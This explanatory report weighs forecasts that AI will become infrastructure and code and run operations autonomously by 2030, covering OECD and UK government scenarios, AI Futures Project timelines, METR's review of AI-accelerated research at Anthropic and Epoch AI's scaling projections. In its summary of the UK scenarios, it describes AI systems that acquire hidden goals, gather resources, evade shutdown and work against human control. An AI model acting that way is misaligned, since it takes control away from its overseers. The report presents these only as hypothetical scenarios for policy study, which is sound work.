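# Will AI become national infrastructure, and write code and run operations on its own, by 2030?

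## What is being forecast, and what would count as its coming true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, translating, recognising images or solving problems. Since late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, most of the attention has gone to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. The first chatbots replied to one request and waited for the next. Many newer systems work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without a new instruction at each one. They can open files, run programs and search the web along the way.

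Forecasters, AI companies and governments have made large claims about what AI will do by about 2030. In the fullest version, whole economies run on AI as they run on electricity, and it is no longer just a product that individual firms decide to buy. It writes software and runs operations with little supervision, in many languages. Some forecasters expect this well before 2030, others expect it by about 2030 if developers can keep building larger models, and others don't expect it for decades.

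### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast combines four claims: AI will become infrastructure, write code on its own, run operations on its own, and handle tasks in many languages. Any of them could come true without the rest. AI might write nearly all new code without becoming infrastructure, if every firm could still cancel its subscription and keep working more slowly. A hospital might depend on AI for every appointment letter while a clerk still approves each one, so the AI would not be acting on its own.

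In this report, autonomous coding means that people set the goal and judge the result, and the AI system writes, tests and changes the code in between. Autonomous operations means that AI runs a continuing process, such as a computer network or a back office, and people step in only for exceptions. The glossary of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's set of possible futures for British policymakers, defines autonomy as the ability to operate without direct human oversight, which fits both definitions.

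The evidence for the four claims also comes in two kinds. Evidence of capability shows what an AI system can do under test conditions, and evidence of deployment shows what firms, homes and public services use it for. A laboratory can establish a capability in an afternoon, but evidence of deployment comes from business surveys, staffing figures and, sometimes, the effects of service outages.

The usual measure of coding capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series. The Government Office for Science quotes METR figures in which the horizon at a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office adds that the measure covers particular tasks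 at partial reliability and does not imply that models are equally autonomous in other kinds of work.

### When a tool becomes infrastructure

Nobody chooses the road network the way a firm chooses a tool. The firm weighs the tool's price against its benefit, and if the tool disappoints, the firm drops it and bears the loss.

The American legal scholar Brett Frischmann gives the most useful account of the difference because he starts from what people do with a resource rather than who builds it. Frischmann (2005) argues that infrastructure creates value as an input to many kinds of production, many of which benefit society in ways that market prices don't capture. The P2P Foundation's *Open Internet Infrastructure* reproduces his three conditions from an article in *First Monday*. First, many people can use the resource without using it up for one another (nonrival consumption). Second, demand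 for it comes mainly from what people produce with it. Third, people use it to produce many kinds of things, including public goods and goods that nobody sells.

Electricity easily meets the second condition, because people want it almost entirely for what it powers, such as lights, refrigerators and lathes. It also meets the third, because steelworks, schools and kitchens all depend on it. The first is harder to meet, because a kilowatt-hour that one household uses is gone for everyone else. Users do share the grid, and they don't get in each other's way until demand nears its capacity. In *Infrastructure* (2012), Frischmann allows for this by requiring only that consumption be nonrival over an appreciable range of demand.

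AI is split in the same way. A trained model is a large file, and making another copy takes nothing away from existing ones. But the chips and power needed to run it are scarce, and while one firm is using them, others can't. Whether AI meets Frischmann's first condition in 2030 therefore depends a good deal on how much computing capacity is available.

The conditions do not clearly settle even familiar cases. Technology Liberation Front's *Schools Are Not Infrastructure* (2008), a post on a technology policy blog, objects that Frischmann lists schools among his examples although they meet none of his conditions. The objection goes too far on the third condition, since schooling contributes to almost every kind of work, but it has force on the first, since a full classroom cannot take another pupil. Petrol stations are a hard case for the opposite reason. Road transport cannot do without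 them, yet economists generally don't count them as infrastructure, because a station can cover its costs at a small scale and sells by the litre in an ordinary market. Much of today's AI trade looks more like petrol stations than like roads, with competing suppliers who charge by use. Infrastructure is best treated as a matter of degree, judged for this forecast by how badly other activities would fare without it.

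People often confuse infrastructure with what economists call general-purpose technologies. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described these technologies by three features. Most sectors use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them, which in turn make the original technology worth improving. Electricity also qualifies as a general-purpose technology, because the electric motor let factory owners lay out their machines in new ways and many kinds of household appliances followed.

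Some technologies belong to both categories, but others belong to only one. A sewer network is infrastructure but leads to few inventions. The computer chip is a general-purpose technology but not infrastructure, because a chip already in use keeps working if its maker closes. AI could meet Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology well before 2030 and still not be infrastructure. It would become infrastructure only if other activities came to rely on a shared supply, whether through the market or by public decision, as in the national programmes of South Korea and China.

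### Readings that someone could check on 31 December 2030

A forecast as loose as "AI will code on its own" is hard to judge true or false, so the table gives each claim a weak and a strong reading. The readings and their thresholds were written for this report, and no forecaster or official body has adopted them.

| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | In most OECD countries, more than half of firms with ten or more staff tell the statistics office that they use AI. | In several large economies, a day without the main AI services halts work across many sectors, as a power cut would, and the law obliges suppliers to keep the service running. |
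| Coding | AI completes well-defined tasks of several days, more often than not, from a written brief. | AI maintains a large product without engineers for a year, including repairs, new features and security. |
| Operations | In bounded processes such as a help desk or invoicing, AI handles most cases from start to finish and staff take the exceptions. | AI runs an essential service, such as a telephone network or a benefits office, for months with nobody on shift. |
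| Languages | AI does everyday tasks in the fifty most widely spoken languages about as well as in English. | AI does long, many-step work in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to learn from, at about its English success rate. |

These rows require different kinds of proof. A good test result would settle the weak reading on coding. The strong reading requires a company that has dismissed all its engineers or never hired any. A company that keeps three on call for emergencies would not count. One well-documented company would be enough, because the claim is that a company can operate this way. A single example would not establish the infrastructure claim, which is about whole economies.

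The weak and strong readings also differ in how close they are to being met. The weak reading on coding was already close in February 2026, since a 12-hour horizon is a day and a half of an engineer's time and one more doubling would make it three working days. Anyone who argues that autonomous coding will not arrive by 2030 presumably means something closer to the strong reading.

### The OECD's four scenarios

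Two official exercises from 2026 set out what governments might reasonably plan for. Both consist of scenarios, worked-out possible futures with no probability attached.

In February, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper that does not represent its official views. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and described four possible paths for AI. Their evidence runs to October 2025.

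In the first scenario, Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025. They are easier to use and firms have built more products around them, but they still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, and need detailed prompting and review. The historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots.

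In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant. It does well-scoped jobs that would take a person hours or days, while people define the job, supply the context and check important decisions. Hobbs and colleagues compare this path with the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s, when researchers had already found the easy ones.

In the Progress Continues scenario, AI improves as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. It carries out many entirely digital professional tasks that take about a month, such as a software project, while people give high-level directions and set limits. The systems still learn imperfectly on the job and do worse in messy physical or social settings.

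In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. It pursues broad strategic goals and revises them when circumstances change. Robots handle complex work in many industries but still mostly lag behind human workers.

To make the paths concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended existing trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The software engineering column relates to the claim that AI will write code on its own. The other two columns cover ordinary computer and website use, which much office work depends on.

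| Path to mid-2030 | Software engineering | Using a computer | Navigating websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | over 1 month | 14 days |
| Progress Accelerates | over 1 month | over 1 month | over 1 month |

Each day in this table represents 24 hours of human labour, because the annex counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Two such days equal six eight-hour working days, and 24 equal 72 working days, or more than three months on the job. Even the slowing path therefore satisfies the weak reading on coding.

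The bottom row of the range sets a ceiling of 4 hours in 2030, which was already below METR's 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The steady-progress path also looks conservative. It starts from a horizon of 137 minutes, although the annex also quotes 217 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. From either value, doubling every seven months reaches 12 hours only in the second half of 2026 or later. One measurement on software tasks does not rule out a plateau from now on, but it would have to be at a higher level than the one in the paper.

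But all these lengths assume that the system succeeds only half the time. Requiring an 80% success rate cut GPT-5's horizon from 217 minutes to 26, and an employer would usually want better than 80% before leaving a process unattended. The accelerating path also assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. The scenario arrives in 2027 if the figure is 30%, in 2034 if it is 3%, and in 2037 if there is no acceleration.

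The paper offers less on languages. AI has reached human parity on one test of translation between widely spoken languages, but its reasoning scores drop substantially in low-resource languages. The OECD rates language ability from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, and rated the best systems of late 2024 at 3. They would reach 4 if progress slows or continues at the same pace, and 5 only if it accelerates. Because the scale combines the number of languages with grammar, tone, knowledge and reasoning, a 4 doesn't show whether a speaker of a small language would get the same service as an English speaker.

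### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, published its scenarios in June 2026 with the label "not a statement of policy". They update a set it devised in 2023. For that earlier set, the office named five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, producing 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most varied and informative.

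The new edition scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. Capability is how far AI improves and in which fields. Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries build the leading systems, and what it costs to use them. Security is whether AI stays under control and how well criminals and hostile states exploit it. Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they grant it. Labour displacement, which the earlier edition treated as part of adoption, covers AI's effect on jobs. Global cooperation covers rivalry and shared rules between states.

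| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the low end of what the office finds plausible for 2030. In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028, public opposition is considerable and the economic gain is minimal, but AI still writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. People remain better at open-ended work and at setting goals, and the systems occasionally need human intervention. This scenario meets the weak reading on coding but not the strong one.

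AI is as capable in Open Frontier as in Slow Burn, but it moves closer to being infrastructure because it becomes cheap and available. Models that anyone can download and adapt come close to the best commercial ones, prices fall, and firms give AI significant access and autonomy. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, which creates what the office calls "global infrastructural dependency".

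In the next two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks, writes all code and completes tasks of a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, reviewing output and dealing with clients, and unemployment remains stable. But many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails, which partly meets the strong reading on infrastructure. Organisations have to choose where to use scarce computing capacity, so Frischmann's first condition may not be met. In Transformation Economy, large enterprises operate with minimal staff, agents carry out whole projects, and people only give final approval to strategic decisions. Apart from Take-Off, this scenario comes closest to the strong reading on operations.

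In Take-Off, automated AI research speeds up progress so much that from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training and controls critical systems, but people dismiss the warnings because of race pressures. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems in Open Frontier too, and some of those systems gather resources and evade shutdown, but in Take-Off the leading system itself works against human control.

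None of the six uncertainties concerns languages, so the fourth claim has no place in the British range.

### What the absence of probabilities means

Hobbs and colleagues assign no likelihoods because they judge that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four paths. The specialists they consulted had expectations that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but they held them with low confidence and disagreed widely. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work and adds that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. Neither exercise supports the view that autonomous coding will arrive early or the view that economic change will take decades, and it is a misreading to cite either Take-Off or Slow Burn as the British government's forecast.

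The choice of range is still a judgement. The OECD paper includes a scenario in which AI plateaus at about its 2025 level. The British set has no such scenario, and its lowest capability score is closer to the OECD's Progress Slows scenario. The evidence for the two was gathered eight months apart, which may explain part of the difference. The British scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. The office concedes that this could prove wrong if law, cost or the habits of organisations get in the way, and much of the disagreement between the fast and slow views is over whether they will.

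When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it assumed high AI capability, set aside Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and used the other three.

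## The view that autonomous coding arrives well before 2030

The forecasters who expect autonomous coding earliest publish probabilities, which the official scenarios don't include, and revise them every few months. They expect AI to take over software engineering between 2027 and 2029, and most other computer work soon afterwards. Their main reason is that AI companies now use AI to develop AI. If each generation of models helps build the next, progress should speed up, and extending the past trend would give dates that are too late.

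### How AI could speed up its own development

An AI company improves its models largely by trial and error. Researchers think of a change to how they train a model, code it, test it on a small scale and keep it if the results improve. The changes they keep let the company train a more capable model on the same chips, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

Until about 2023, people did nearly all of this work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes the change in *When AI builds itself*. Its staff first used chatbots to generate short snippets of code, which they copied into their text editors. By 2025–26 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. Agents can also run experiments and report the results. A better model does all this faster and with fewer mistakes, so the company makes the next improvement sooner and then uses the improved model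 to work on the following one.

The company can also run many copies of a model at once. In his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

People still contribute mostly "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth testing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will acquire that too. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields a model can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Where models have been able to do this, they have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his estimate that an automated researcher would do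 roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human one, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop for nights or weekends.

Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount, though, because coding is only part of the job. Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with a formula called Cobb-Douglas. If AI multiplies the code that researchers produce by *M*, and coding takes up a share *β* of their time, their research output grows by a factor of

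*U* = *M*^*β*

as long as nothing else they do gets faster. If coding takes half their time, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. Even this is generous, because the formula lets extra code make up for a shortage of ideas, and it leaves out the chips that experiments need. For progress to speed up dramatically, AI has to take over much more than the coding.

### The forecasts and their dates

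The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating coding and then AI research. The group forecasts a milestone called the automated coder, which a company reaches when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company might still keep some engineers, so the milestone is slightly weaker than the strong reading of autonomous coding, in which AI maintains a large product for a year without human engineers.

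In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks an automated coder is as likely as not to have arrived. New measurements had led both men to shorten their estimate of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody has measured this requirement, and the group later conceded that it may not correspond to any finite time horizon.

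Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project added two methods in August, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The group trusts the speed-up method most. In its simple version, the forecaster subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 times when the automated coder arrives. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

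Kokotajlo's central date moves less than one might expect when the starting speed-up changes. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 times in April. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, starting at 4 gives September 2027 and starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months would also push his central date to early 2030. The evidence for the doubling time is thin, because it comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's own staff and compares a median from some of the heaviest users in 2025 with a geometric mean in 2026.

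A reader of the AI Futures Project blog raised a more basic objection in a comment, that a speed-up multiplies what a human coder produces, so even a large one yields nothing if the human produces nothing. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair sign of how much coding it has yet to take over. That is plausible for writing code to a plan, but less so for deciding what to build. Another reader quoted Kokotajlo's published forecast page, which gave a median of October 2027 using the speed-up method, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. The forecast comes from the full model, in which the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more tasks.

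All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further and expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

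People at the companies have also given early dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated the odds of AI building its own successor. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, discussed automating long research projects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports OpenAI's target for an AI researcher.

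| Forecaster | Stated | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | Possible in 2027 if the trend holds |
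| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others | September 2026 | Months-long research projects | Could be automated by mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
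| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The companies' targets are not forecasts, and companies that are raising money have reason to sound confident. But some of the same people are also asking governments for help in slowing down. In a joint statement that Clark reprinted, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The AI Futures Project gives such beliefs a little weight. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one will arrive by then, so the fact that some of them do expect one must be some evidence that it will.

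Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as the technology allows. Its forecast dates would move later if companies or governments deliberately slowed development, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is specific enough to check, which is unusual for a scenario. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as that amount of detail allowed. Its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a similar but slightly stronger milestone was 2030, so slower progress than the scenario describes would not by itself prove him wrong.

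The AI Futures Project published its first grading in February 2026, covering the predictions for 2025. In April it used a working estimate of roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

In the August grading, the group also checked the story itself. They thought the passage on coding automation in early 2026 was very accurate, and the gap of about six months between the leading American and Chinese models was about right. But in the scenario, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority by mid-2026, which had not happened. The leading American companies were also less secure than the scenario's fictional company. The largest numerical error was the forecast of public attention to AI. The authors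 had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping software research when the story began, which put reality further behind the scenario on that measure.

The authors chose the measures and are grading their own work. Even so, events moving at three-quarters of the scenario's speed is a good result for a forecast that many people would have called extreme. The misses are mostly about politics and institutions, which is a reason for caution in using the scenario to predict how quickly the wider economy will change.

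In November Lifland and colleagues reported that AI was speeding up progress by more than *AI 2027* had assumed for that date, putting reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure alone. The comparison depends on a single estimate from METR.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR produced that estimate between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reproduces a METR chart on which the yearly gain rises from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025. METR calculated that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after that point as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

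METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. In spring 2026 Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump to Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 would mean AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

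Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, including the evidence on compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

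The number also depends on how METR calculates it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation to 1.7 in another's, and METR then reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models that outsiders cannot test. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

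Anthropic's public position was more cautious. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under twofold. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would probably have pictured a smaller speedup.

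The difference affects Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

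### How much of the research AI does on its own

Despite the doubled pace, Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous work. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. The gap between the claimed 12-fold gain and the measured doubling fits the earlier arithmetic, in which ideas and chips hold back the rest of the work.

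By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The term covers work that Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has published a check of those ratings.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises American policymakers to rethink slow timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index may not measure quite the same thing, but if it kept rising at the same rate, it would pass 50% in early 2027.

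Extending the current trend in a straight line could mislead, because companies hand over the easiest work first, and that is the work agents have done so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it may fill many baskets quickly and still leave people to climb for the rest.

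METR ran a similar test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because contestants had already found the easy gains, but researchers at leading companies face much the same situation. Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

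### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research for a while without causing a continuing acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight other economists call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They distinguish this from full automation of AI research, which some writers had treated as enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

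The argument over an "intelligence explosion" is largely about whether gains in AI capability raise research productivity faster than they raise the work needed for further gains. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the work needed for the next one. If it also makes AI research 1.5 times as productive, the next doubling takes a third longer, and progress slows even if no human is involved. If it makes research three times as productive, the next doubling takes a third less time, and progress keeps accelerating.

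Nobody has good numbers for this. Two researchers who worked on the paper wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They listed several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

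The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of research, that each advance costs more than the last, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened the last point, at least for Anthropic, though its evidence comes from benchmark scores, while Naam's comes from work inside a company.

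In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared METR's trend and *AI 2027* with newer data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff actually give to AI. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released enough detail.

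Both findings can be true, because models may be improving twice as fast on tasks with clear answers while gaining much less on messy ones. Patel's argument holds only for research where a model can check its own work. Some of that research is very valuable, such as the search for faster training methods, which are easy to recognise once found, but choosing which problem to work on is much harder to score.

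The disagreement matters less for coding than for the wider claims. Kokotajlo's simple calculation reaches an automated coder in 2028 without assuming that growth in the speed-up itself accelerates, and a slower trend could still get there around 2030. The forecast that AI will automate all white-collar work soon afterwards depends much more on the feedback. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the fast view seriously, disagrees with the November forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody slows development.

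## The view that continued scaling gets AI there by about 2030

AI could do most of what forecasters expect by 2030 without speeding up its own development. Since about 2010, developers have improved their models largely by giving them more computing power, which researchers call scaling, and some forecasters think five more years of it will be enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, gives the fullest statement of this view in *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned the report. Epoch says the conclusions are its own, but Google is investing heavily on the assumption that scaling will continue.

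Epoch finds it hard to rule out rapid automation of AI research, which it names as a key way AI could progress faster than it projects.

### Why Epoch extends past trends

Epoch measures how fast each input to AI has grown, looks for the causes, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The most important input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. The trend also continued after the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so Epoch doubts that another invention will change it before 2030.

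The second step is from compute to ability. Once models begin to improve at a task, more compute usually makes them better at it fairly predictably, so Epoch extrapolates scores on benchmarks that already show progress. It can't do this for tasks that every model still fails, so it gives no date for AI that matches skilled people at all mental work and describes its forecasts of ability as a minimum.

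Differences in training compute explain only about 45% of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. A thousandfold increase in compute should still clearly raise scores, but the relationship is too loose to reliably predict the year a model will pass a particular test.

### The training run of 2030

If the trend holds, the largest training run of 2030 will take about 10^29 operations (FLOP), about a thousand times as many as the largest models of 2025 took. Epoch compares this increase to the step from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page in 2019, to GPT-4. The largest computing cluster of 2020, running at its peak of about 10^18 operations a second, would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete the 2030 run.

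| Input | Recent growth per year | Epoch's projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5 times | About 10^29 operations |
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9 times | $100–200 billion |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |
| Total capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3 times | Equal to 600 million of Nvidia's H100 chips |

Epoch AI's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, puts the cost of building the cluster at over $100 billion, while the full report puts it at $200 billion. A developer can use the same cluster for many models, so each model's share of the cost would be billions of dollars.

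Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make similar projections in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide. They estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts. They calculate that training compute will rise about 3,000-fold if it keeps growing fivefold a year, but they write in their summary that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. The two figures probably cover different periods, since fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five.

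### What scaling would mean for coding and other work

Epoch predicts that by 2030 AI will fix bugs and add features to software on its own, and that it will write difficult scientific programs from ordinary-language descriptions of well-defined problems. The forecast rests largely on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from public software projects, and the best models were solving about 70% of them when Epoch wrote. If the trend at the time continued, models would solve nearly all of them in 2026. In 2027 they would do the same on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take a person about eight hours. METR measured a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, which suggests that this timetable may already be too slow.

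Neither benchmark includes a large open-ended job, such as building a new database from a few broad requirements, and Epoch knew of no benchmark that tested such work thoroughly. Epoch compares coding agents to junior engineers, who can do a lot of work but sometimes need a senior colleague to check their code closely. If AI stays less reliable than people, senior engineers' time will limit how many agents a company can use. The forecast therefore satisfies the weak reading of autonomous coding but not the strong one.

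Bengio and colleagues similarly say that if progress continues at its current rate, AI will by 2030 complete well-scoped software tasks that would take an engineer several days. They start from half-hour tasks, which AI completes 80% of the time, and assume that the length of task it can complete this reliably doubles every seven months. About eight doublings between February 2026 and the end of 2030 would bring that length to roughly 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, which is longer than the several days they forecast.

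They have reason to be cautious, because an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses and the test tasks don't include the missing information and coordination problems of real projects. They also treat all four of the OECD's scenarios as plausible, including the one in which progress stalls. They say where the trend leads by 2030, but not how likely it is to last.

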